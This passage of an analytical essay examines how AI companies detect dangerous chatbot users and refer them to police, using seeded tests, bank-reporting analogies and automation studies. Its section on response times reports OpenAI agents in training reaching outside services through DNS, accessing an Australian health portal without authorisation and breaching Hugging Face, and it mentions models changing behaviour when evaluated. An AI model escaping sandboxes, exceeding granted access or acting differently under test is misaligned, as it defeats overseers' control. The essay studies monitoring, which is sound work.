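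The rule also restricts NCMEC. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had matched one of four images attached to an email, and an NCMEC analyst opened the email and all four images. The Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC counts as part of the government for this purpose, or at least acts on its behalf, and that the analyst had carried out a search. NCMEC therefore avoids opening files that no company employee has viewed. It can't label unopened files or judge how serious they are, so police may receive an image of ongoing abuse with nothing to mark it as more urgent than an old one.

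Getting a warrant can add days or weeks to a case, the Guardian reported in January 2024. If a detective spends two hours on each application, the applications alone take five working weeks for 100 unopened reports. The reporting form lets a company state that an employee has viewed the file. According to Grossman and colleagues, some companies leave that field blank even when an employee has viewed the file, and officers then have to seek a warrant they may not need.

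The same issue could arise with chatbot conversations. OpenAI's reviewers read a threat before the company refers it, so police can argue that they are only repeating the reviewer's search. That argument is weaker for messages the reviewer didn't open. If the reviewer read only a model's summary of the warehouse worker's conversation over five evenings, a court that follows *Wilson* might decide that nobody had searched the conversation before the police did. The court would probably still excuse the lack of a warrant in his case, because police can search without one when a life is in immediate danger. If a company reported users without any human review, officers would have to rely on that exception far more often.

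### What banks' reports suggest

A former OpenAI investigator has proposed that AI companies report dangerous users the way banks report suspicious customers. American banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect a transaction involves money laundering or certain other crimes. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, which keeps them in a database that investigators can search. Banks and other financial businesses filed about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal year 2023.

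The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 their systems produced about 16 million alerts, from which the banks filed about 640,000 reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4% of the reports. If that rate held across all 19, about one alert in 625 led to follow-up from law enforcement.

The economist Előd Takáts explains how such a system can fill up with weak reports in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, a bank watches its customers and reports suspicious transactions, and the government uses the reports to choose whom to investigate. The government fines the bank if it fails to report a transaction that proves to be money laundering. A moderate fine makes the bank watch carefully, but if the fine is excessive, the bank reports transactions that it doesn't find very suspicious,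 and the government can no longer pick out the ones that matter. Takáts argues that the American evidence fits the model.

A simplified version can be applied to an AI company. Let r be the cost of preparing a report and D the penalty for not reporting a user who later attacks. The company saves money by reporting anyone whose risk of attacking is above:

p = r / D

Suppose a report costs $1,000. The company has reported 100 accounts with a 10% risk of an attack to the police, along with 1,000 with a 1% risk and 10,000 with a 0.1% risk. Each group contains 10 future attackers. The police can investigate 100 people and choose them at random from the reports.

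| Penalty for not reporting | Risk above which the company reports | Accounts reported | Future attackers reported | Attackers the police investigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 2% | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| $500,000 | 0.2% | 1,100 | 20 | about 2 |
| $5 million | 0.02% | 11,100 | 30 | fewer than 1 |

The highest penalty makes the company report three times as many attackers, but the police reach almost none of them. Takáts suggests lowering the fines and charging the company a fee for each report. In the example, a $9,000 fee would raise the cost of a report to $10,000. Combined with a $500,000 penalty, this would bring the number of reports back down to 100.

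The result depends on the police choosing at random. If the company told them which 100 accounts it considered most dangerous, they could start with those and reach 10 attackers at any of the three penalties. In Takáts's model, the bank can't pass on its suspicions so precisely. An AI company could attach a risk rating to every report, but the penalty would discourage honest ratings. If it rated a user as low-risk and he then killed someone, the victim's lawyers would quote the rating in court, so the company would be safer calling every case urgent.

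Defenders of bank reporting object that the 4% figure counts only cases where an investigator contacted the bank. Investigators also search the database without telling anyone, sometimes years later, and a report that meant little by itself may connect two suspects. The criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, says that in about 87% of the cases it recommended for prosecution between 2022 and 2024, the main suspect appeared in at least one report from a financial institution.

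That number includes routine reports of large cash transactions as well as suspicious activity reports. It also doesn't measure how much of the database investigators use, since nearly every prosecuted suspect may appear there even if most of its contents are never used. Still, it is good evidence that a report can be useful even if nobody follows up on it soon after it arrives.

Stored reports would probably be less useful against planned attacks than against money laundering, which tends to continue for years and leaves records, so a late investigation can still succeed. Starting to investigate the warehouse worker on Saturday can't prevent anything. Storage could help when there is more time. If OpenAI had filed a report on the Tumbler Ridge attacker in June 2025 and another complaint had led the police to look her up during the next eight months, they could have found it. The drawback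 would be a government database of people who had written something alarming, nearly all of whom would never hurt anyone.

A bank normally has 30 days from detecting suspicious activity to file a report, but must phone law enforcement at once if the matter needs immediate attention. AI companies would need the same two routes, and the urgent route would matter far more to them than to banks. They would also start with less information, because a chatbot company may know only a customer's email address, while banks have to verify their customers' identities.

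### The man in Palm Beach County

The police can add to a company's report, as they did in the case of a 25-year-old Goldman Sachs analyst who told ChatGPT how he would abduct, rape and kill his former girlfriend. She had left him after six months, and in March 2026 he began writing to the chatbot about her. "I'm gonna kill her by the end of this month," he wrote, according to court records cited in Hindustan Times' *Goldman analyst arrested after telling ChatGPT he wanted to murder ex-girlfriend*. He described waiting for her with flowers in the car park of her gym and shooting her if she refused to take him back.

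OpenAI reported a former Goldman Sachs analyst who had told ChatGPT he wanted to kill his ex-girlfriend to the FBI. Six days before his arrest in May, the FBI passed two months of his chats to the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office, according to NDTV's *Ex-Goldman Sachs Analyst Told ChatGPT He Wanted To Kill His Ex-Girlfriend*. The deputies then had the messages, a suspect, a possible victim and a likely location.

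The police then found evidence that was unavailable to OpenAI's reviewers. When they checked on the woman, she told them she had broken up with him by phone because she was afraid of how he would react. She had blocked his number and Instagram account, but he kept contacting her from app-generated numbers. She gave them screenshots of sexual and threatening messages. Prosecutors could therefore charge him with aggravated stalking as well as written threats to kill and illegal use of a mobile phone.

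He pleaded guilty to all three charges on 13 August. The judge accepted a deal that spared him prison and a felony conviction, after the woman had agreed to it. He received eight years of probation, and has to wear an electronic monitor for two years and attend a programme for violent partners.

The reporting chain worked, but it may have been slow. IBTimes UK's *'If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can'* dates his stated intention to kill her to March. If his threat to do it "by the end of this month" also dates from March, that deadline had passed at least a month before the sheriff's office received the chats. The press accounts don't say when OpenAI reported him to the FBI, so any delay could have occurred before the monitor flagged him, in OpenAI's queue, or at the FBI.

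The deputies' copy of the chats also lacked ChatGPT's replies, the same omission that the Brazilian farmer's lawyer complained about. A deputy who read the man's messages concluded that they showed "rehearsal and planning". Without the replies, the deputy couldn't tell whether the chatbot had discouraged the man, played along or asked the questions that drew out the details. The man had told ChatGPT that he owned guns, but his lawyer says he didn't. Because the man pleaded guilty, no court had to decide whether he would have carried out the plan.

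## Testing the whole chain from misuse to response

Nobody has published when the Palm Beach case passed each stage. A company can still test its own chain by following a set of dangerous cases from the first message to the response and recording the stage at which it misses any of them.

### From six rates to one

Suppose a company has measured all six factors in the product formula. The rates below are invented. The monitor's rate is the product of the rates for the two stages in the earlier example (0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855).

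| Stage | Rate | Cases left, out of 1,000 | Cases lost here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring covers the case | 0.95 | 950 | 50 |
| The monitor flags it | 0.855 | 812 | 138 |
| A reviewer opens it in time | 0.8 | 650 | 162 |
| The reviewer judges it correctly | 0.8 | 520 | 130 |
| The company takes the right action | 0.9 | 468 | 52 |
| The recipient acts in time | 0.7 | 327 | 141 |

The product is about 33%, so about one dangerous case in three gets an adequate response. A perfect detector would raise this only to 38%, because later stages would lose 82 of the 138 cases that the monitor now misses. Raising the recipient's rate from 0.7 to 0.9 would help more, bringing the product to 42%.

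The calculation leaves out what each improvement costs. A company can retrain its own classifier but can't hire police officers, though it can make their work easier. For example, OpenAI is offering investigators training and AI tools for child safety cases, according to *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (The Indian Express, 2026).

If all six stages in the chain were equally reliable, each would have to work about 96% of the time for 80% of dangerous cases to get an adequate response.

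### Hard cases that fail at every stage

Multiplying average rates can mislead, because a threat that is hard for the monitor to recognise is often hard for the reviewer and the police to recognise too. Suppose half of all dangerous users state their plans bluntly and half only hint at them, while the other three rates are the same for both groups.

| | Blunt threats | Veiled threats | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
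| The monitor flags it | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.855 |
| The reviewer judges it correctly | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| The recipient acts in time | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Adequate response after all six stages | 60% | 15% | 37% |

The averages match the rates in the first table, but the true result is 37%, not the 33% obtained by multiplying them. Multiplying would be correct if each stage's losses were independent, but here the stages tend to lose the same cases, so the product is too low. The company would get the right answer by testing reviewers only on flagged cases, where they are correct 83% of the time, and the recipient only on the cases it receives, where the rate is 77%.

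The simple product also overstates the benefit of better detection. A perfect detector would add about three percentage points, not more than five, because most of the extra cases it catches are veiled threats that reviewers or the police would then miss. If dangerous users learn to veil their threats, the overall rate will fall towards 15%, even though no stage has become worse at handling either kind of threat.

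A company could make the opposite mistake by testing every stage on blunt threats, which are easier to write. It would then report a response rate of 60%.

### Seeded tests, from design to score

In a seeded test, a company puts made-up dangerous cases into its live system, so it knows exactly how many there are.

The test cases have to look real. A test team could take old cases, including some that reviewers dismissed, change the details and play them out over several days from ordinary accounts with believable histories. The team would include both blunt and veiled threats and give each case a deadline, such as the Friday in the warehouse worker's case. It would also need harmless lookalikes, such as a novelist asking about rifles. Otherwise, a company could get a perfect score by escalating everything.

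Reviewers and their managers shouldn't know which cases are made up or when a test is running. A few people outside the review team keep the list of made-up cases.

The test has to stop before a report reaches the police. When a manager approves a referral, software can check the account against the list of test accounts and hold back the report if it matches. In case the software fails, a member of the test team should also approve each referral before it leaves the company. That person has to be on call day and night so that the test doesn't delay real referrals. The made-up users should have addresses that the company controls, so that a report sent by mistake can't lead the police to a stranger's home.

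A test that stops there doesn't cover the recipient. If a police force agrees, the company can send it practice reports and time how long officers take to identify the person and decide what to do. Officers who know it is an exercise will probably do better than usual.

The team then scores each stage separately. Suppose it seeds 60 dangerous cases, all in traffic that the monitor covers.

| Stage | Cases that reached it | Cases that passed | Rate |
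|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the monitor | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| Opened before the deadline | 48 | 40 | 83% |
| Judged serious | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Approved for referral | 30 | 27 | 90% |

The company would have referred 27 of the 60 cases in time, or 45%, with a 95% interval from 33% to 58%. Because the test follows the same cases throughout, the team can multiply the stage rates without the error described above. But the reviewers saw only cases the monitor had flagged. The team could put the 12 missed cases straight into the review queue and score them separately to learn how the reviewers would handle them.

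Small tests can find a weak stage but can't measure a modest improvement in the whole chain. To detect a rise in the overall rate from 33% to 38% with reasonable confidence, a company would need about 1,200 seeded cases before the change and 1,200 after it. It would need only about 50 each time to detect the monitor's improvement from 85.5% to 100%, which caused the rise.

The results also depend on the quality of the made-up cases. A team that hasn't thought of a code word won't put it in a test, and the monitor probably won't recognise it either. Audits of unflagged traffic are still needed alongside seeded tests because they can turn up wording that nobody at the company had imagined.

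### What airports and laboratories found

Airports have used seeded tests for decades. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat, and the software then tells her that the picture was a test, so nobody has to stop the passenger. Using data from such tests at an Australian airport, Meuter and Lacherez (2016) found that screeners' accuracy declined later in a shift when bags arrived quickly. A company could use seeded alerts to find out how long its reviewers can work before they start missing threats.

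Undercover testers who carry fake weapons through a checkpoint test both the screener and the response to an alarm, while projected images test only the screener. In 2015, ABC News reported that testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had got banned items past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off an alarm, which a count of alarms would have recorded as a successful detection, but the officer who patted him down didn't find the fake explosive taped to his back.

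Clinical laboratories use blind samples, which look like ordinary patients' samples but have contents known to the sender. Hansen, Caudill and Boone (1985) sent such samples to 13 laboratories that tested urine for methadone clinics. The share of samples wrongly reported as negative ranged across laboratories from 0% to 100% for cocaine and from 0% to 33% for methadone. The researchers concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew were tests.

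This supports the main objection to seeded tests, that people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. If reviewers spot the made-up cases, perhaps because the accounts are new or the messages too neatly written, the company will measure their best work instead of their usual work. Worse, a reviewer might mistake a real threat for a test and give it less attention.

A company can check for this by asking reviewers after each round to guess which alerts were made up. If they guess no better than chance, suspicion can't have helped them more with the made-up alerts than with the real ones. It may still have made them more careful with every alert. That would be useful if tests ran all year, but if the company tests for only one week, it will overestimate how well its reviewers perform during the rest of the year.

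Pistillo and colleagues note that AI models increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. If a company uses a language model to close alerts before people see them, it also has to consider whether that model can tell a seeded case from a real one.

### Tests of ChatGPT's alerts to parents

AI companies have not published end-to-end tests of their misuse monitoring that use planted cases. The closest outside tests are of ChatGPT's warnings to parents. A parent can link their account to their teenager's. If OpenAI's systems find signs that the teenager may be in danger, a small team of reviewers decides whether to alert the parent. These alerts are mostly about self-harm rather than misuse, but they pass through similar stages.

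In October 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group known until that year as the Center for Countering Digital Hate, tested four pairs of accounts for its report *Safety Not Found*. The pairs were in the United States, Canada, Britain and Ireland, according to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. Each teenager's account gave an age of 13. The researchers linked each pair at least a day before testing, then sent the same 30 questions from every teenager's account: ten about suicide and self-harm, ten about eating disorders and ten about drugs and alcohol.

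The British and Irish parents received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents received none, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days. No parent received a warning about eating disorders.

Two of the four parents received alerts, but a sample this small is compatible with a true alert rate anywhere from 7% to 93%. It is also weak evidence that the alerts work better in Europe. If two of the four parents had been alerted at random, both would have been on the same side of the Atlantic one time in three.

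OpenAI replied that the method doesn't reflect normal use and that it is hard to draw general conclusions from it, as quoted in Independent en Español's *ChatGPT escribió una nota suicida*. That is a fair objection to the group's separate finding that 41% of ChatGPT's first answers were harmful, since few teenagers ask 30 such questions in a row. It is a weaker explanation for the missing alerts, because an unusually alarming series of questions should be easier to flag.

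The test can't show where the two alerts went missing. The monitor might not have flagged the American and Canadian accounts, or a reviewer might have judged them harmless, or the software might have failed to deliver the message. OpenAI could find out from its own records, which is a big advantage of running such a test inside the company.

A few weeks earlier, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, had run a larger test, reported in *ChatGPT for Teens*. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent and played four invented teenagers in crisis, including a 14-year-old who asked for a plan to end her life. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and explicitly mentioned suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. OpenAI aims to alert parents within an hour, but no parent got an alert at all.

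OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and later added this to its help page. The testers checked their accounts and found that only some had been linked that long. They stand by their conclusion but don't say how many had been. If only six had been linked long enough, finding no alerts among them would be compatible with a true alert rate of up to 46%.

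The institute also received four alerts on two accounts that it had used for weeks.

| | Before the August update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 990 | 450 |
| Messages that called for crisis help, according to psychiatrists | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts to the parent | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | 3 hours and 3 days after the first serious disclosure | Within an hour of testing on the subject |

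Dividing alerts by messages would make the system look worse than it is, because a parent who has already been warned about a suicide risk doesn't need 250 more warnings. The time to the first useful alert is a better measure. After the update, that time was within OpenAI's one-hour target on both subjects. But the alerts didn't include the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether the danger was from that evening or the week before.

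The Youth AI Safety Institute infers from these results that alerts depend more on weeks of worrying history than on how serious a message is. However, the British and Irish alerts arrived within 15 minutes on recently created accounts, which counts against this. The institute's two older accounts were also on a paid plan and had been linked for longer than its new ones. OpenAI's three-hour rule could explain some of the missing alerts on the new accounts, but it can't explain why the American and Canadian parents, who had been linked for at least a day, received none.

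OpenAI disputes the Youth AI Safety Institute's findings more broadly, telling WHYY that the testing doesn't accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice (*Report says new ChatGPT teen mode poses 'unacceptable risk' to youth safety*). The institute discloses in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* that it takes money from technology companies, including some whose products it evaluates.

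Researchers can also test the response alone, without relying on a monitor, by reporting a problem themselves. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has since changed its name, did this with harmful content from ChatGPT and published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Someone may have read a report or fixed the problem without replying, but the person who sent the report has no way of knowing.

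### How long each step takes

A test should also record three intervals:

total time = time from use to flag + time from flag to review + time from review to halt

OpenAI has disclosed all three for one incident, which involved its own AI agent and no outside user. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It wasn't supposed to have internet access, but it found a way to reach a public chatbot through DNS, the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use.

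The monitor flagged this about 15 minutes later, and a person began reviewing it 3 minutes after that. OpenAI stopped the run only after about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות*, citing Fortune, reports that an automatic mechanism should have halted the training but failed, so engineers had to stop the run by hand.

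Nearly 90% of the total time therefore passed after a person had started looking. A monitor twice as fast would have saved 7 or 8 minutes, while a working automatic stop could have saved more than two hours.

These times are probably a poor guide to how fast OpenAI responds to dangerous users. The company can stop its own agent without worrying about privacy, a mistaken ban or a police visit. Engineers were also available to look at the alert within minutes, whereas an alert about a customer may wait in a queue.

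These times also come from a case that the monitor caught. OpenAI later found other agents that had reached outside services through DNS, and its monitor had rated some of these cases as less severe than they were. People also misread some alerts. When an agent hadn't obtained the information it was looking for, they assumed it had failed to get out, even though it had already contacted an outside service. Another agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September.

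An average response time that includes only flagged cases would leave out the missed ones, which get no response at all. It is better to publish the share of all seeded cases that get a response within an hour, a day and three days, counting a missed case as a failure at every deadline. A company could then see, for example, that it would stop 60% of people who planned to act in three days but only 20% of those who planned to act the same evening.

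The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets, by OpenAI's agents shows why a fast alert may not be enough. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach about a week later. But a monitoring tool had already alerted staff on 27 June that agents were using an improvised message board to move through the company's network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call investigated and decided the evaluation could continue.

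OpenAI has since built a larger monitoring system and replayed the recorded incident through it. The new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI believes an alert that early would have given its staff time to step in.

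The replay tests only the monitor. Whether 30 hours would have been enough depends on what people would have done with the alert, and in June they had let the evaluation go on. OpenAI also built the new system after studying this incident, so detecting it again is an easier test than detecting something new. The company would learn much more from a seeded test with a different kind of escape, at a time the staff on call didn't expect.

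### Separate studies of sepsis alerts

Hospitals have studied sepsis detection and response separately. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly, and many hospitals use software that monitors patients' records and alerts staff when it seems likely.

Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis warning system made by Epic, an American medical records software company. They compared its scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan in 2018 and 2019. At the alert threshold they examined, the system identified 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Epic has since revised the model, so these figures may not describe the current version.

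Adams and colleagues (2022) studied the response to a different system, called TREWS, at five hospitals between 2018 and 2020. They looked at 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the software had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. Some of the researchers had a financial interest in the company that sells TREWS.

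A hospital can't combine the two results into a response rate, because they come from different software and different patients. The accuracy study doesn't show whether staff acted on correct alerts. The response study excludes the patients TREWS missed, so it could have found the same benefit from quick responses even if the software had flagged only a tenth of patients with sepsis.

It also doesn't prove that speed saved lives. Staff may respond sooner to patients with clear symptoms, who are easier to treat correctly, and later to patients whose other illnesses hide the sepsis. A ward with enough nurses may answer alerts faster and also give better care overall. Adjusting for recorded differences between patients removes only part of this problem.

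Comparing fast and slow reviews at an AI company would have the same weakness. Reviewers open the most alarming alerts first, so the users they reach quickly are the ones most likely to attack, and quick review could appear to make attacks more common. The comparison would be fairer if the company assigned extra reviewers to randomly chosen shifts. Attacks are too rare to use as the outcome, but the company could measure how many seeded cases each shift handled before the deadline.

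### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear plants and railways have long used them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) presents one for an imaginary AI company. The company hires a red team to get dangerous help from its AI and measures how much effort this takes. It then enters the result into a risk model, along with estimates of how many people would try to cause harm, how long they would persist and how much more damage they could do with the AI's help. If the safeguards make misuse difficult enough, most of these people give up and the estimated risk stays below a limit the company has set.

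The argument also has to stay true after release. If someone publishes a new way around the safeguards, misuse takes less effort and the estimated risk rises, so the company has to fix the weakness before the risk passes the limit. The argument therefore has to account for response time, because people can use the weakness until the company fixes it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) asks for something similar in five steps. A developer first states what its safeguards must achieve and whom they must stop. It then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, and plans how to reassess them after release. Finally, it explains why the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute counts user monitoring as a safeguard, along with model refusals and limits on who gets access.

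Both documents are mainly about people who need the model's help, such as someone trying to make a biological weapon. The warehouse worker doesn't need its help, so a safety case could be right that the model gives him no useful help even if the company never tells anyone about Friday.

A safety case for referrals would need a different claim, for example that the company reports 80% of users who reveal a serious plan at least a day before they mean to act. Seeded tests could provide most of the evidence. Ideally, an outside body would write the test cases, because a company that writes its own can unintentionally make them easier.

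### What companies publish

Companies release some information about every stage, but none of it adds up to an end-to-end response rate.

| Stage | Published | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which of its own agents' activity OpenAI monitors | Share of customers' conversations that monitors can read in context |
| Flagging | OpenAI's sensitivity on difficult test cases; Anthropic's flag rate on live traffic | Sensitivity on live traffic |
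| Review | Anthropic's weekly number of human reviews for its internal agents | Share of alerts about customers that people open in time |
| Judgment | Anthropic's overturned bans | Share of true alerts that reviewers dismiss |
| Action | Anthropic's banned accounts; OpenAI's police referrals | Declined referrals, and the time from flag to referral |
| Recipient | NCMEC's counts of usable reports | What the police did with reports of planned violence |

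The best information about speed and human review concerns the companies' own agents. OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes if its agents misbehave in testing, according to CyberScoop. It has not published a target or results for how quickly staff are alerted when users threaten violence. Pistillo and colleagues complain that companies' disclosures about the work they hand over to agents are voluntary, sporadic and based on each company's own measures. The published figures on misuse have the same problem. Anthropic counts all bans over half a year, while OpenAI counts police referrals over a quarter, so the two can't be compared.

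OpenAI's promised Community Safety Report could fill some of these gaps. OpenAI plans to publish the first edition in early 2027 and a new one every six months after that. TecnoAndroid reports that the editions will contain data, anonymised examples and information about the measures OpenAI has taken to reduce risks. The examples can show how reviewers think, but OpenAI chooses them, and it can't include an attack plan that its monitor failed to detect.

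To calculate how reliable even part of the chain is, outsiders would need to know how many alerts about violence reached a person, how many of those alerts were opened within a day, how many were escalated and how many of the escalated cases the company referred. They would also need the results of seeded tests, because counts of alerts leave out the cases that monitoring missed.

A company has some reason to keep such numbers private. If it announced that its monitor misses most threats written in slang, dangerous users would know to write in slang. Publishing only an overall rate for each stage would reveal much less, and the company could show the details to a regulator in confidence. Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for internal agents, in which a US government task force would set a minimum standard and companies could report to officials directly.

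## How the degree of automation changes reliability

With full automation, a company could ban the warehouse worker on Tuesday night, or report him to the police, before any employee had read what he wrote. His case couldn't get stuck in a queue, and no reviewer could wrongly dismiss it. But no employee would catch the mistake if the system flagged a user who was only writing a novel.

### Which work the software takes over

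*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the warehouse worker's case, software would gather his messages from all five evenings, turn them into a danger score, choose a ban and close the account.

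Each stage can have its own level of automation. In the stage where an action is chosen, for example, software might offer a reviewer several options, act unless she objects, or act without her input. The degree of automation increases when software gets more authority within a stage or takes over a later one.

| Measure | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking flags | Scores and sorts them | Read them and decide what to do |
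| Blocking a reply | Everything | Nothing before the block |
| Ending a chat | Everything | Nothing before the chat ends |
| Suspending an account | Flags the account and may also close it | At OpenAI, assess flagged accounts |
| Notifying a parent of a teenager's distress | Flags the conversation and sends the message | Decide whether to notify the parent |
| Reporting to the police | Flags the conversation | Decide and make the report |

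OpenAI is automating more of these measures, including ending chats that fixate on violence. When a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will also answer more cautiously about anything the user could misuse, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the company's October 2026 announcement. OpenAI didn't define the warning signs.

OpenAI already lets software decide who gets the teenage version of ChatGPT. Constantin reports that adults it mistakes for teenagers can prove their age through an outside verification service, so the mistake is a nuisance they can correct. A person whom software wrongly reports to the police has no comparable remedy.

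### What happens when the automation fails

In 2014, researchers in Germany and the United States combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The tasks included flying, air traffic control and controlling unmanned vehicles. They ranked the degrees of automation and the results in each experiment, then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Tau is 1 if the result rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it falls every time, and 0 if there is no consistent pattern.

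| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| People's awareness of what was happening | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally improved performance while the automation worked and made people worse at taking over when it failed. The evidence on workload was weaker. Higher degrees of automation reduced workload in six experiments, increased it in two and made no clear difference in four.

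The trade-off was strongest when software went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that covered this change, the average tau was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. This is probably because people who still choose the action themselves have to keep following the situation.

For a company monitoring misuse, this suggests that software that ranks alerts harms a reviewer's judgment less than software that tells her to dismiss them. But the −0.90 is much less certain than it looks. Judging by each experiment's results, it can only come from two of the six, both by the same three researchers, two of whom also worked on the meta-analysis.

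Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. The meta-analysis also recorded only whether differences were statistically significant, so it can't show how large they were. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces.

When the automation broke down in these experiments, people had to do the task by hand. OpenAI's engineers had to do the same in September 2026, when an automatic stop failed and it took about two and a half hours to halt a training run. But people can't take over detection. If the invented company's monitor stopped working, its 12 reviewers could read only about 228 of the day's 10 million conversations. People's skills matter most for judging alerts and deciding how to respond, because there are few enough alerts for people to handle by hand.

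Newer research suggests that adding a person doesn't always make an AI judgment more reliable. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. They did worse particularly in tasks that required a decision.

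People and AI working together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better to begin with, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse, presumably because people overruled it in the wrong cases. A company therefore shouldn't assume that its reviewers improve on its model. To check, it could have the model and the reviewers judge a set of seeded cases separately, then have the reviewers judge them again with the model's help.

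### The case for more automation

The most obvious reason to automate is the amount of work. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. If a person spent five minutes on each, the company would need more than 650 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week, not counting the time spent reviewing accounts that they cleared. OpenAI sent about 700 child safety reports a day in the same six months.

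Automatic responses are also faster. A classifier can block a dangerous reply before the user reads it, which no reviewer could do. When a backlog has built up at the invented company, an alert can wait more than a week for a reviewer, so even a rather inaccurate automatic response could prevent more harm than a careful human one that comes too late.

Software can also apply one set of criteria to every case, at any hour and in many languages. When the criteria change, it can recheck a year of stored cases overnight. A team of reviewers would need weeks to do the same and would disagree about some cases.

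Language models are not perfectly consistent, however. In the Ash audit, the judging model often flagged a conversation in one reading but not in another. A company can reduce this variation by having the model read each case several times, which costs far less than having several people read it.

Checking suspected child abuse images all day can harm reviewers' mental health, and automation also spares them the images that software can handle reliably. Users may prefer software too, because it means fewer strangers read their private conversations.

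Finally, an automated chain is easier to test. Measuring a modest improvement in the response rate can take more than 2,000 seeded cases. That many would overwhelm a team of reviewers who read 228 alerts a day, but software could process them in an hour. The test would also show how the software performs in everyday use, provided it doesn't distinguish the seeded cases from real ones.

### Reporting with and without human review

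The invented company's monitor produces 285 alerts a day, of which 85 are true and 200 false. Suppose reviewers open 80% of the alerts in time, confirm 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones, and the company reports 90% of the confirmed cases to the police.

| Step | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts from the monitor | 85 | 200 |
| Opened in time | 68 | 160 |
| Confirmed by a reviewer | 54 | 8 |
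| Reported to the police | 49 | 7 |

If the company reported every alert automatically, the police would get all 85 true cases instead of 49, along with 200 false ones instead of 7. Suppose they can follow up on 100 reports a day and can't tell which are true. They would reach only about 30 of the true cases, because 70% of the reports they picked would be false. With human review, they could follow up on all 56 reports and reach 49 true cases.

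The comparison changes with the number of reports the police can handle.

| Reports the police can follow up each day | True cases reached with human review | True cases reached with automatic reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 6 |
| 50 | 44 | 15 |
| 100 | 49 | 30 |
| 164 | 49 | 49 |
| 285 | 49 | 85 |

Human review limits the result to 49 true cases a day, however many officers are available. As long as the police can't follow up on every alert, automatic reporting reaches more true cases if:

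police capacity × precision of the alerts > true cases that survive human review

At 30% precision, the two designs reach the same number of dangerous users if the police can follow up on about 164 reports a day. If they could follow up on all 285, automatic reporting would reach 36 more dangerous users a day, but officers would also visit 193 more harmless ones, about five for each additional dangerous user.

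A monitor with fewer false alerts would help automatic reporting more than it would help human review. The next table varies the number of false alerts but keeps the 85 true alerts and the police capacity of 100. Reviewers can still read 228 alerts a day, so they read every alert once the total falls below that.

| Precision of the alerts | Alerts a day | True cases reached with human review | True cases reached with automatic reporting |
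|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 850 | 16 | 10 |
| 30% | 285 | 49 | 30 |
| 50% | 170 | 61 | 50 |
| 61% | 139 | 61 | 61 |
| 75% | 113 | 61 | 75 |

Automatic reporting does better when more than about 61% of alerts are correct. The better classifier in the earlier example raised the invented company's precision to 57%, slightly below that threshold.

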